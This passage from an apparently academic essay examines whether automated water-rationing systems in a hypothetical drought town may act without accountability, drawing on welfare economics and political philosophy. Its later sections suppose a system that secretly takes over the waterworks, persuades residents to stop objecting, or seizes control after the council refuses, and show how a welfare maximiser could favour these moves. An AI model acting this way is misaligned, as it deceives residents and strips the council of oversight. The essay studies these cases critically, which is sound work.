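Besides the argument from domination, which concerns what unchecked power does to people, there is an argument about whether the actor has any right to use that power. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher adapts David Estlund's argument against rule by experts. Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and constrain how people take part in public decisions. Applied to the drought town, his argument has roughly this form.

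1. An actor that makes binding decisions for other people needs a right to do so.
2. Making good decisions does not by itself give it that right.
3. The right also requires a procedure that the people bound by the decisions can understand and take part in.
4. If nobody can follow how a system decides or contest its decisions, there is no such procedure.
5. So the system has no right to decide, even if it decides well.

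The second premise is plausible in private life. An accountant may know that she would manage her neighbour's money better than he does, but this doesn't entitle her to take over his bank account. Estlund argues that political experts are in the same position, and that even if they know best, they would need something more to have authority over everyone else.

Niko Kolodny attributes the objection to a concern about hierarchy. In *The Pecking Order* (2023) he argues that people have a claim not to be the inferiors of others, and that unequal power over decisions can make them so. Elections help because each citizen has an equal opportunity to influence who governs. But Kolodny is concerned with one person's inferiority to another, and an automated system isn't a person. If nobody controls the system, all the residents are equally powerless, and it isn't obvious that any of them is anybody's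 inferior. His argument therefore gives residents a stronger reason to object to a system controlled by a firm or a small group of officials than to one that nobody controls.

Instrumentalists such as Richard Arneson reject the third premise. They think whether political power is justified depends on its results, and that elections and other forms of accountability matter only because they tend to prevent bad results. The drought town shows why this view is attractive. If the unanswerable system's advantage of 12 units over the council represents hospital treatment, insisting on the council could mean letting some patients die so that everyone else can have a say. An instrumentalist would have to consider that wrong, unless losing accountability would lead to something worse later.

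Defenders of the argument can point to the usurping general, whom many people would oppose even though his laws match parliament's. Instrumentalists can reply that people react this way because real usurpers are dangerous, and that they can't set the reaction aside when considering a hypothetical case. This reply is hard to refute because nobody has lived under an unaccountable ruler whose good conduct was certain.

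A better reply starts from disagreement about what counts as a good result. Suppose half the residents think the hospital should get water first, and the other half think the market gardens should. Being good at rationing can't give the system a right to settle this question, because nobody can judge how well it rations without answering the question first. Even if there is a correct answer, as an instrumentalist may believe, somebody still has to decide what the town will treat as correct. This reply doesn't rely on a reaction to an imaginary general, but it gives residents no reason to object to a machine that reliably provides something they all want, as they might all want pure drinking water.

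The residents might also vote to install the system that answers to no one. They would then have had a say once, but they couldn't reverse the decision, and people who moved to the town or grew up there later would never have had a say. An elected council, by contrast, has to stand for election again every few years.

### On whose behalf a machine acts

All three arguments concern whom a machine acts for. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma considers machines, such as self-driving cars, that make decisions without continuous human input but are not themselves morally responsible. Such a machine acts as a *moral proxy*, deciding on behalf of some human agent. It is often unclear whether that agent is the machine's user or someone who can control many such machines at once, such as its designer or a regulator. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem.

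The problem matters partly because, as Thoma shows, the right decision isn't the same for everybody when the results are uncertain. In one of her examples, an automated rescue centre can send a team to only one of two accidents. The team would certainly save one person at the first, and would have an even chance of saving three people or nobody at the second. The expected number of lives saved is higher at the second, 1.5 against 1, but many human coordinators would choose the first, and Thoma finds this neither irrational nor immoral.

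A designer faces a different choice, because the rule she writes will apply to many accidents. If 100 independent cases arise, always choosing the first accident saves exactly 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is under half a per cent. She would be unreasonably cautious to program the machines to choose the certain rescue. So a machine that acts for the designer should choose the second accident, even though a machine that acts for an individual coordinator may be right to choose the first.

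This matters for responsibility because people can fairly ask others to judge their decisions from the position they were in when they made them. Thoma gives another example, in which a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. Staying in its lane carries a 0.3 per cent chance of killing that person. Changing lanes carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision that kills two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such cases, staying leads to about 300 deaths and changing lanes to about 200.

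If the cars stay in their lanes because that is what their owners would do, it seems unfair to blame the designers for the extra 100 deaths. If the cars change lanes because that saves more lives, it seems unfair to blame an owner whose car kills two people in a manoeuvre she would never have chosen. Thoma concludes that this is a problem for the popular view that users and designers share responsibility for what a machine does. Each has a claim to be judged from their own position, and the machine can't satisfy both claims when they call for different actions.

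Thoma's argument still allows users and designers to be responsible for different things. An owner could be responsible for driving a car with faulty brakes, and the designers for its rule about changing lanes. A machine acting on someone's behalf also doesn't make that person responsible if they have no control over it. Thoma notes that designers might program a machine according to their best estimate of what its users value, without letting users change anything. In that case, most of the responsibility should probably remain with the designers.

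Both answers to the moral proxy problem have drawbacks. Machines that act for their users may make choices that almost certainly produce worse results overall. Machines that act for designers or regulators give companies and governments control over decisions that many people used to make for themselves. People worried about domination or hierarchy would object to this transfer of control even if it saved lives.

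In the Medicare incident, there was little doubt about whose proxy the agent was, because OpenAI had both developed it and set it to work. The company had to answer for it, whether as user or as designer. A town's water system is more complicated, because the council is its user and the designer may be a firm in another country. The residents are neither, so whether anyone answers to them depends on whose proxy the system is. If it acts for the council, they can complain to the councillors and vote against them. If it acts for the firm, they have to rely on a court or a regulator, since they don't elect the firm's directors. If nobody can instruct or stop the unanswerable system, it is hard to see how it could be acting for anyone.

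### Whether subjection is a loss of welfare

These arguments could show that acting without accountability wrongs people without showing that it makes their lives worse. Whether it does depends on what welfare is. Three residents living under the unaccountable system illustrate the differences. Ana is upset because she knows that nobody can overrule the system. Ben would be just as opposed if he knew, but he wrongly believes that the council is still in charge. Clara knows the truth and doesn't mind.

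| Does the system's unaccountability reduce this resident's welfare? | Ana | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Yes | No | No |
| Preference satisfaction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Control over one's environment | Yes | Yes | Yes |

According to hedonism, only pleasure and pain affect welfare. Ana loses something because she is upset, and the same distress would be just as bad if a false rumour had caused it. Ben loses nothing unless he finds out. Oddly, this implies that a machine could avoid harming people by hiding that it had taken power. A hedonist can still condemn the deception for its likely effects, but not for the subjection itself. Since distress already counts in the outcome utility $u$, a hedonist who measures welfare does not need a separate actor cost $c$.

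On a preference-satisfaction theory, people are better off to the extent that they get what they prefer, whether or not they know it. Ben's welfare falls because he prefers an accountable actor and doesn't have one. Some versions count only preferences about a person's own life, to avoid saying that someone's welfare depends on the fate of a stranger in another country. Ben's preference meets this restriction, at least where it concerns his own water. Clara has no such preference, so her welfare doesn't fall. On this theory, then, being subject to unaccountable power makes everyone worse off only if everyone objects to it. The theory also counts an objection based on prejudice the same as one based on principle, unless its defenders add a further restriction.

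Martha Nussbaum's list of central capabilities in *Creating Capabilities* (2011) includes control over one's environment, part of which is being able to participate effectively in the political choices that govern one's life. If this ability is part of welfare, all three residents are worse off. This includes Clara, who might never have voted, because a capability is a real opportunity whether or not she uses it. The size of the loss presumably depends on what the system controls, since a machine that runs only the park fountain takes very little control away from anyone.

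Nussbaum presents her list of capabilities as a minimum that a just society owes each person, not as a scale for adding up welfare, and she denies that more of one makes up for a shortage of another. A planner who used her list to justify subtracting a few units from each resident's total would depart from her view.

The theories disagree most sharply about Clara. Nussbaum distrusts contentment as a guide because people who have long gone without something often stop wanting it. Clara may have stopped minding only because she saw no prospect of change, much as a slave might come to feel at ease with a kindly master. Or she may have thought carefully and decided she would rather spend her evenings on something other than water policy. It would then be strange to insist that she is worse off, when neither her feelings nor her own ranking of the options supports this.

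Her actor cost is zero in either case, so asking her to choose between actors will not reveal a loss. A planner who thinks she has lost something anyway would need to justify that claim on other grounds.

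## How maximising welfare goes wrong when it leaves the actor out

Clara doesn't mind who rations her water, but if most of her neighbours do, a planner who ignores their objection can pick the wrong system for the town. *Outcome-only maximisation* means choosing the option with the highest social welfare, calculated as if everyone's utility depended only on the outcome. A planner who follows this rule in the drought town picks the unanswerable system. Whether the residents' preferences support that choice depends on how much they mind who rations their water.

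### When the ranking is wrong

Let $G$ be the total outcome gain from having the unanswerable system $U$ instead of the answerable system $A$, and let $C$ be the total extra actor cost:

$$G = \sum_i \left[u_i(x_U) - u_i(x_A)\right], \qquad C = \sum_i \left[c_i(U) - c_i(A)\right]$$

Outcome-only maximisation prefers the unanswerable system whenever $G$ is positive. Once a planner subtracts the actor costs, the answerable system has the higher total whenever $C$ is larger than $G$. The maximiser therefore ranks the two systems wrongly, by people's full preferences, exactly when

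$$0 < G < C$$

and choosing the unanswerable system then loses $C - G$ units of welfare. Suppose 80 of the 100 residents have actor costs of 0 for the council, 2 for the answerable system and 10 for the unanswerable one, while the other 20 have none.

| Who rations the water | Outcome total | Total actor cost | Full total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | 5,800 | 0 | 5,800 |
| Answerable system | 6,600 | 160 | 6,440 |
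| Unanswerable system | 7,000 | 800 | 6,200 |

The outcome gain is 400 and the extra actor cost is 640, so the wrong choice loses 240 units on one schedule. If the drought goes on, the losses add up to 2,400 at a discount factor of 0.9 per schedule.

If the 80 residents' welfare loss from the answerable system stays at 2 units each, that system ranks higher once their loss from the unanswerable one exceeds 7. At 7, the difference of 5 units each totals 400, which cancels the unanswerable system's advantage in other respects. The ranking also depends on how many people object. With losses of 10 and 2, the answerable system ranks higher if more than 50 residents object. This matches majority rule only because each objector is 4 units worse off overall under the unanswerable system and everyone else is 4 units better off. If the objectors' loss were 14 instead of 10, 34 of them would be enough.

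The council ranks last whether or not we count the welfare residents lose because of who acts. It would overtake the unanswerable system only if the 80 residents' loss from having that system act exceeded 15. So in this town the maximiser is right to prefer a machine to the council, but it chooses the wrong machine.

Giving more weight to the worst-off doesn't prevent the error. A planner who looks only at outcomes and judges each option by its worst-off resident also prefers the unanswerable system, by 70 to 66. Under full preferences, a single objector is enough to make that choice wrong, because she scores 60 under the unanswerable system and 64 under the answerable one.

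Better forecasting doesn't help either. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that a policy can come close to the best one, but they measure "best" by outcome welfare, so a policy with no error at all would still choose the unanswerable system. Their safety filter wouldn't stop it, because installing that system raises outcome welfare.

They also point out that, under their assumptions, information other than people's utilities can only break ties between equally good states. If a designer treats "who decides" as separate from people's utilities, it can settle a choice between two systems that ration equally well, but it can't outweigh an advantage of even one unit. The residents' objection can have more influence only if it enters through their utilities.

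### When every resident disagrees with the maximiser

The loss of 240 comes from weighing some residents' losses against others' gains, so a critic could dispute the units. Now suppose that all 100 residents have a cost of 2 if the answerable system acts and 10 if the unanswerable one does. Each resident prefers the answerable system, by 64 to 60. The maximiser still picks the unanswerable one, because it gives each resident an outcome utility of 70 rather than 66. No choice of units or weights can justify this, because no resident prefers the unanswerable system.

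The maximiser's choice still satisfies the Pareto principle when the principle is applied only to outcomes. Everyone gets a better outcome from the unaccountable system, so a rule based only on outcomes must rank it higher. But the choice violates the principle when it is applied to people's full preferences, which include preferences about who acts.

The lawyers and economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (2001) proved the theorem stated in their article's title, *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*. A method is non-welfarist if its ranking depends on anything other than individuals' utilities, as it does when a judge insists that the punishment fit the crime whatever the effect on anyone's well-being. The theorem assumes that the method is continuous, meaning that its scores don't jump when people get slightly more of some good.

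The town example illustrates the reasoning. Suppose the unanswerable system offers a ration worth 70 and the answerable system offers one worth 62. After actor costs, every resident values each option at 60, but the outcome-only maximiser scores the first 800 units higher. If a little more water raises the answerable system's ration to 63, every resident strictly prefers it, but the maximiser still chooses the other. Whenever a method ranks one option above another although everyone is indifferent between them, a small enough improvement to the lower-ranked option will make everyone prefer it while the method still ranks it lower.

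By this definition the outcome-only maximiser is non-welfarist, since its ranking doesn't depend on the residents' utilities for the options they actually face. Kaplow and Shavell (2003) take a much broader view of well-being in *Fairness Versus Welfare*. They include anything people value, even a taste for fairness, with the weight people actually give it. They deny only that fairness should have any further weight. A planner who followed them would have to count the residents' dislike of unaccountable systems.

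Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang objected that the theorem covers only a society with a single set of utility functions, and that extending it across societies requires stronger assumptions. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed in a reply, but said this didn't matter for their purpose. It doesn't matter for the town either, because the town has only one set of residents.

No real town has 100 identical residents, so a defender of the maximiser might object to the example. Kaplow and Shavell faced the same objection to their own examples, in which everyone is in the same position. They conceded that such cases are rare but argued that they test a principle most clearly. If a rule fails in the simplest case, the complexity of another case is not a reason to trust it there.

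Patching the maximiser so that it ranks options by outcome totals except when everyone prefers otherwise can make its rankings circular. Kaplow and Shavell raised this objection when the legal scholar Richard Craswell suggested a patch of this form for theories of fairness. The same problem arises here if we add a third system, which answers only to the 50 residents who live north of the river. The northerners have an actor cost of 2 for it and the southerners have an actor cost of 10.

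| System | Outcome utility per resident | Full utility, north | Full utility, south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to no one | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Answers to the north only | 68 | 66 | 58 |
| Answers to the council | 66 | 64 | 64 |

North and south disagree about whether the northern system is better than each of the other two, so the patched maximiser ranks those pairs by outcomes. It puts the unanswerable system above the northern one, and the northern one above the system that answers to the council. But everyone prefers the council's system to the unanswerable one, so the patch applies and puts the council's system higher, which makes the ranking circular. Adding up full utilities avoids the circle, giving totals of 6,000, 6,200 and 6,400.

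### Where the actor goes missing

A welfare calculation can leave out the actor because of what researchers ask people, when the calculation takes place, or what the planner counts as welfare. Each problem needs a different fix, and better data is enough only when the problem is what researchers ask.

**The questions.** Berdoz and Wattenhofer's agent would ask a sample of residents to rate "anticipated future societal states". If the descriptions say how much water people get but not who decides, a resident who would lose 10 units under the unanswerable system still answers 70. Designers have a practical motive for asking this way. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026), a paper on sharing decisions among several agents, says that researchers have too often reduced fairness to outcomes, and attributes this to measures that are elegant and simple to compute. It proposes asking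 instead whose preferences shaped the decision.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, find a related confusion in the training of AI systems. Developers collect people's judgements about a single norm and treat them as preferences that take everything into account. A resident asked which schedule shares the water most fairly can truthfully name the unaccountable system's schedule without saying that she wants to live under that system.

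A surveyor can fix this by naming the actor in each question, but only if the model can represent the answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the usual way of inferring utilities from behaviour, which assumes that a person chooses option $k$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(k)])$. If $\beta$ is large and positive, she nearly always picks the option she values most, and if $\beta = 0$, she picks at random.

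Suppose a resident chooses the answerable system over the unanswerable one nine times out of ten, because it is worth 64 to her and the other 60. A modeller who knows her outcome utilities but leaves out the actor has to explain why she usually chooses an outcome worth 66 over one worth 70. No positive $\beta$ fits, because with any positive value she would choose the 70 more than half the time. The best fit is about −0.55, which describes a person who tries to get the outcome she likes less. Observing a thousand more of her choices would only make the modeller surer of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that even favouring simpler models can't rule out such readings of human behaviour.

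Berdoz and Wattenhofer's model begins after somebody has delegated the decisions. By then, every schedule the unanswerable system could set has the same 800 units of actor cost, so a perfect record of the residents' objections is useful only to someone who can still decide whether to install the system. The town needs a comparison made before delegation, with "don't delegate" among the options, and surveys alone won't provide that.

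**The theory of welfare.** A planner may know exactly how many people object, and how strongly, and still leave their objections out because he thinks they have nothing to do with how well anyone's life goes. A hedonist leaves out any objection that causes no distress. A preference-satisfaction theorist may leave objections out by counting only some desires. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, sets out the usual restrictions on which desires count, and these differ considerably in how they affect preferences about who acts.

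- Many theorists count only desires for things wanted for their own sake. If a skier wants snow in the mountains for a trip that she then has to cancel, the snow does her no good. This removes instrumental actor preferences, whose effects are in the outcome utilities anyway.
- Some count only what a person would want if she knew the facts. Someone with an undiscovered allergy to cherries may be longing for cherry pie. This would remove an objection to the water system that rests on a false rumour, but a resident who passes the fixed-outcome test can object with all the facts in front of her.
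- Others exclude desires about matters remote from a person's own life, which still leaves in a preference like Ben's about his own water.

None of these restrictions excludes the drought town's objectors. To exclude them, a planner would have to add a restriction against preferences about process as such. He would have to defend it by argument, because evidence about how many people have such preferences doesn't bear on whether they should count. If he appealed to Harsanyi, he would also have to reconcile the restriction with Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy, which Heathwood quotes and on which the ultimate test of what is good for a person is "his own wants and his own preferences".

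### A takeover that nobody notices

Suppose the unanswerable system secretly takes over the waterworks. The council still meets, but its schedules have no effect, and everybody believes the councillors are still in charge. Suppose too that the 80 objectors' actor costs consist entirely of distress at knowing who decides.

If only felt distress counts, the secret takeover scores 7,000, because nobody is distressed. The same takeover done openly scores 6,200, and the answerable system scores 6,440. A system that maximises felt welfare would therefore rank the secret takeover above both.

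Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, bases hedonism on the experience requirement, according to which something can benefit or harm a being only by affecting what her experiences are like. On that view, the secret takeover harms none of the 80 if it changes nothing else they feel. Preference-satisfaction theories imply otherwise, as they did in Ben's case. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), from the Happier Lives Institute, gives the example of someone who wants to have climbed Everest, not merely to believe she has. If an objector's ranking of the two actors is worth 10 units whether or not she finds out, the total for the secret takeover is also 6,200.

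Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known argument on this side. The machine would give a person any experiences she liked while she lay connected to it, but many people say they would refuse to plug in. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, warns that the example is more complex than its popularity as a refutation of hedonism suggests. People might refuse because they fear a breakdown or worry about the family they would leave behind. The secret takeover is a cleaner case in one respect, because it changes a single fact about the residents' lives and leaves their families, work and friends real. But people may also react to it as they do because they suspect the secret would come out.

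A hedonist can give that suspicion some weight. Suppose discovering a secret takeover would upset the residents twice as much as an open one, so that each objector loses 20 and the total falls to 5,400. If the chance of discovery is $p$, the expected total from hiding the takeover is $7{,}000 - 1{,}600p$, which exceeds the answerable system's 6,440 only when $p$ is below 0.35. So a maximiser of felt welfare has this reason to be honest only while it is bad at hiding things.

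Adopting a preference-satisfaction theory doesn't protect the town if the system learns about preferences by asking people. Berdoz and Wattenhofer list as a practical limitation their assumption that people can observe and evaluate the whole state of society when they report their utilities. A secret takeover makes this assumption false. The 80 objectors wouldn't know about the takeover, so they would truthfully report 70, and the system would record a total of 7,000, just as a hedonist would. Designers who accept a preference-satisfaction theory might therefore build a system that behaves as if hedonism were true.

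The theory also has a gap. If the system persuades the 80 residents to stop minding who rations their water, the full total rises from 6,200 to 7,000 without any deception about who is in charge. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's model excludes this by assuming that utilities never change, but that assumption is unlikely to hold for an agent that talks to residents every day.

### Imposing the best option

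Suppose a system makes none of these mistakes. It counts the 80 residents' actor costs accurately, whether or not anyone is upset, and correctly concludes that the answerable system is best, at 6,440. It proposes to ration the water on those terms, and the council refuses. The system takes control of the waterworks anyway and offers the councillors the power to question, suspend and reverse its schedules.

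Letting the council reverse everything can't produce the option that the system ranked first, because the council would begin by reversing the takeover. For the arrangement to last, the system must deny the council at least the power to dismiss it. The councillors may overrule every schedule, but whoever decided that this system should set the schedules answers to no one. In the notation used earlier, the outcome is still worth 66 to each resident, but it comes about under a different authority.

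If each of the 80 objectors loses 10 units of welfare under a system that imposed itself, as they would under the unanswerable system, the residents' total falls by 800, from 6,600 to 5,800. The council would have provided the same total if the system had left it alone.

The objection is about more than totals. Suppose the residents would be angry for one schedule and then get used to the new arrangement, so that each loses 10 the first time and 2 every time after that. The system would break even on the first schedule and gain 640 on each later one. A maximiser with accurate information about everyone's full preferences would then impose itself, treating the anger as outweighed by the later gains.

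Estlund calls the step from knowing best to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy". *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a paper on government by superintelligent machines, notes that the philosopher Daniel Viehoff rejects the same step without questioning expertise, so his argument would apply even to a system that really knows best. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) separates what the powerful decided from how they decided it and whether they had the authority to do so. The system's calculation bears on what to decide, but even an accurate calculation doesn't show who gave the system authority over the waterworks.

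Joseph Raz's *service conception* of authority is more favourable to the system. On his view, an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. They needn't understand how it reaches its decisions, and *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* suggests they need only judge its track record. A system that had rationed water well through three droughts might then have authority over rationing. But the council's refusal is a decision about who should govern the waterworks, and the system has no record on that. Raz also limits his account to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself, and the residents could reasonably say that choosing who rules them isn't one.

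Urgency doesn't give the system a good reason to act in the example either. The council has already chosen a schedule worth 58 to every resident, and the system only has a better one. Sen pointed out that choices may have to be made before anybody has finished judging the options, and a reservoir keeps emptying while councillors argue. That would be a good reason for somebody to open or close a valve tonight if the council had stopped functioning.

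A further difficulty is who measures the residents' objection. The full ranking of the two systems flips at an actor cost of 7, so an estimate of 6 instead of 10 would put the unanswerable system first. If that system makes the estimate, it decides how much the residents' objection to it counts. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) contrasts AI tools with elections, in which voters settle for themselves how their preferences turn into numbers, with one vote each. An AI system instead assigns utilities to what people say in ways they can hardly follow. A referendum on the water system would measure strength of feeling less finely than the system could, but the residents could check the count.

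*Automatic Authorities* (2024) draws the stronger conclusion that even if engineers could make a system provably beneficial, that wouldn't justify using it widely where the stakes are high. The paper argues that a society that hands over self-government in important matters may no longer be a society of equals. It favours preventing the deployment of all-powerful systems over trying to align them. The example of the imposed water system supports part of this argument, since the system is well informed and well meaning but still objectionable. The example doesn't show that a town would be wrong to install a system it can dismiss.

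### Whether the inputs are to blame

A welfarist can reply that the planner summed the wrong utilities, and that this is no objection to maximising welfare. If the planner uses full utilities instead of outcome utilities, the answerable system comes first both in the town of 80 objectors and when all 100 object. A sum of full utilities also can't violate the Pareto principle over full preferences, because the total rises whenever everyone's utility rises. This reply correctly answers the misranking, and Kaplow and Shavell's broad definition of well-being shows that it isn't improvised.

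A welfarist who believes that only pleasure and pain matter can't call the inputs faulty when the secret takeover scores 7,000, because by her theory nothing is missing from them. She has to accept the result or object to the takeover on grounds other than the residents' welfare. Delegation is easier to deal with, because the list of options is also an input, and a welfarist can insist that it include keeping the decision. But someone other than the system then has to compare keeping the decision with delegating it.

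The reply is weakest against the system that imposed itself, because that system's inputs were accurate. A welfarist could say that its designers had underestimated how much people resent being overruled. The system would hold back if it counted a large enough loss of welfare from imposing itself, but not if that loss lasted for only one schedule. If the loss really is that brief, a welfarist who wants every agent to maximise welfare must say that the takeover was right. She could instead say that whichever actor would produce the most welfare may decide. Somebody would then have to determine which actor that is, and the council could ask what entitles them to decide that. Any answer would raise the same question until it reached an actor whose authority doesn't come from the welfare calculation.

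Many utilitarians would avoid this problem by distinguishing a standard for judging outcomes from a method for making decisions. They can hold that the town would be better off at 6,440 than at 5,800, and also that no machine should seize a waterworks to get it there. This position is consistent, but a designer who adopts Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition of alignment can't hold it, because under that definition an agent that accepts the council's refusal is misaligned if seizing the waterworks scores higher.

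## Whether preferences about who may act should count

When the planner in the drought town counted the residents' objection to an unaccountable water system, the accountable system ranked first. A planner who counts every sincere preference must also count a patient's objection to a surgeon of another race. Philosophers who would exclude some preferences usually argue from cases of prejudice like the patient's, but several of their arguments would also exclude the residents' objection.

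### The case for leaving some preferences out

Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that they find it very disagreeable just to know that a small minority is present. If the majority is large enough, a sum of utilities can favour removing the minority. R. M. Hare replied that nobody's prejudice is really strong enough for this, and that our moral intuitions aren't designed for fantastic cases. But the legal scholar Chang (2000) points out in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* that however mild each person's prejudice, the sum will favour the prejudiced once there are enough of them for each victim. If a hospital's refusal to employ a black surgeon lowers her welfare by 500 units and raises each prejudiced patient's by 2, then 251 such patients are enough.

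In 1977, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a defensible utilitarianism would count only *personal preferences*, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and not *external preferences*, which are for the assignment of goods or opportunities to others. A white applicant to a law school that excludes black students may favour the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one.

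Dworkin called counting people's preferences about what others get a form of double counting. Suppose two households need the last tanker of water equally, and 30 neighbours dislike one of them. If each neighbour would be half a unit happier to see the other household get the water, that household leads by 15 units, although its need is no greater. H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving out the neighbours' wishes would undercount the neighbours. Chang also thinks the phrase "double counting" begs the question, and Dworkin later explained that he had meant it to summarise his argument, not to make it. His underlying concern was that a person's chances would depend on how much others respect or care for her.

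This concern hardly applies to the residents' objection, because the water system isn't a person who goes without something when others think badly of it. The 20 residents who don't mind who rations the water do lose, as each gets 4 units less under the answerable system. But they lose because their neighbours want to be able to overrule the system, which doesn't require thinking less of the 20.

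Dworkin's argument about political preferences is more threatening. A Nazi wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied, and Jews fewer, because of who they are. Utilitarians hold that everybody's preferences have equal weight, so they must think the Nazi's theory is false. Dworkin concluded that they can't consistently treat the Nazi's wish like any other. By the same reasoning, a utilitarian who thinks that whoever rations best may ration would have to ignore the preference of a resident who believes that nobody may govern without being answerable. It would be strange if this resident lost her influence because she had a reason for her preference, while the utilitarian could still count a neighbour's unexplained distaste for the system.

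Chang argues that a utilitarian can, without contradiction, think a theory false and still count the satisfaction people get when others follow it, as Kaplow and Shavell do with tastes for fairness. But he finds the position awkward, since it turns the utilitarian into a kind of pollster, who carries out theories because they are popular, even though she rejects them.

Harsanyi wanted to exclude fewer preferences. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he explains that utilitarians care about satisfying other people's preferences out of goodwill and human sympathy. Goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of malice, so Harsanyi argues that preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice should not count towards social utility. The malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality". Harsanyi's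 rule would count the objection of residents who want to be able to overrule a machine, since they needn't wish anyone ill. It would also count the preference of a patient who bears the black surgeon no malice and merely feels more at ease with people who look like her. Chang reports that Harsanyi later agreed with Dworkin that all external preferences should be excluded.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin calls such exclusions *laundering preferences*. In *Shaping public policies*, he distinguishes input filters, which refuse to count certain preferences, from output filters, which remove certain options however much people want them. Rights usually work as output filters. A right might stop a town from expelling a minority, but Goodin thinks the town would already have disrespected the minority by counting the wish to expel it.

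He looks for grounds for laundering within people's own preferences.

- People's choices may misrepresent what they want, for example because they lack information.
- They may agree to give up their meddlesome wishes if everyone else does the same.
- They may wish that they didn't have a certain preference.
- Their other preferences may imply something they don't admit, as when a driver with plans for the future refuses to fasten her seat belt.
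- The reason for adding up preferences in the first place may rule some of them out, as Harsanyi's appeal to sympathy rules out sadism.

If a patient is ashamed of her prejudice, or a resident wishes she were less nervous about machines, the planner has a reason to ignore that preference. The planner doesn't have this reason when a resident has thought about her objection and stands by it. She might agree to stop minding who cuts her neighbours' hair if they stop minding who cuts hers, but this kind of bargain is much less attractive when they all depend on the same reservoir.

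### The two readers and the book

Economists have a different reason to be wary of preferences about what other people do. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) showed that such preferences can make the Pareto principle conflict with even a very small amount of personal liberty. His example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
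|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | No one reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | No one reads it |

Prude dislikes the book but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would get even more enjoyment from making Prude read it. Deriving the contradiction takes four steps.

1. Whether Lewd reads the book or no one does is Lewd's own business. He would rather read it, so society ranks "Lewd reads it" above "no one reads it".
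2. Whether Prude reads the book or no one does is Prude's own business. He would rather not, so society ranks "no one reads it" above "Prude reads it".
3. Society must therefore rank "Lewd reads it" above "Prude reads it".
4. But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by the Pareto principle society must rank them the other way round.

Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule. Chang would keep the principle and let the two men trade their rights, so that Prude could read the book in return for Lewd's promise not to read it. Sugden objects in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* that the theorem mischaracterises liberty, much as the example of the two shirts suggested.

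Dworkin's filter removes the conflict by counting only what each man wants for his own reading. That leaves Prude's preference not to read the book and Lewd's preference to read it. Neither man then counts as preferring that Prude read it, so the book goes to Lewd.

Preferences about who may decide can produce the same conflict. Suppose a clinic offers one place in which a program, instead of a doctor, chooses the patient's drugs. Vera objects to such programs so strongly that she would take the place herself to keep her neighbour Tom out of it. Tom wants the place, but he would prefer that Vera had to take it and changed her mind. Both would rather Vera took the place than Tom, but if each decides only about their own treatment, Tom will take it. A planner who counts Vera's views about Tom's treatment therefore has a reason to override a choice that seems to be his alone.

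People who value freedom from domination can't easily avoid this problem. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, List (2004) argues that Pettit's idea of freedom, once formalised, is very similar to Sen's condition and leads to a version of the same paradox. Assuming that people never have the preferences that cause the paradox doesn't easily solve the problem there either.

### Welfare preferences and all-things-considered preferences

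A less suspicious reason to exclude these preferences is that people often want things that have little to do with how well their own lives go. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that adding up the preferences people express may not track their welfare or what is morally acceptable. A *welfare preference* ranks options by how good they are for the person herself, while an *all-things-considered preference* also reflects her principles, loyalties and concern for others. Someone may prefer, all things considered, to give a kidney to a stranger without thinking the operation will be good for her.

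A planner who wants to measure welfare might therefore ignore all-things-considered preferences where they differ from welfare. Suppose that of the drought town's 80 objectors, 30 say that living under the unanswerable system would make their own lives worse, and 50 say that they would be fine but oppose it on principle. Each of the 80 ranks the unanswerable system as if it imposed an extra loss of 8 units on her. If the planner counts all 80, their total loss of 640 exceeds the unanswerable system's advantage of 400 in outcomes, so the answerable system wins, as before. If he counts only the 30, the loss is 240 and the unanswerable system wins.

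If the planner also defines welfare by what happens to people, regardless of who causes it, the filter removes the other 30. An actor preference is by definition a preference about who acts when the outcome is the same, so no survey could find one that passes this filter.

The filter is reasonable for measuring welfare. It would be odd to tell the kidney donor that the operation made her better off because she chose it. Sen similarly distinguishes sympathy, which affects a person's own welfare, from commitment, which needn't. But the 50 residents claimed that the town shouldn't install the system, not that they were worse off, so a planner who shows that their welfare is unaffected hasn't answered them.

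### The patient who refuses a surgeon

A patient might refuse a black surgeon because of the surgeon's race, even though a white surgeon would perform the same operation with the same risks. That patient has an actor preference in the same sense that the residents do. Many people would want a planner to count the residents' preference and ignore the patient's, but it is surprisingly hard to state a rule that does this.

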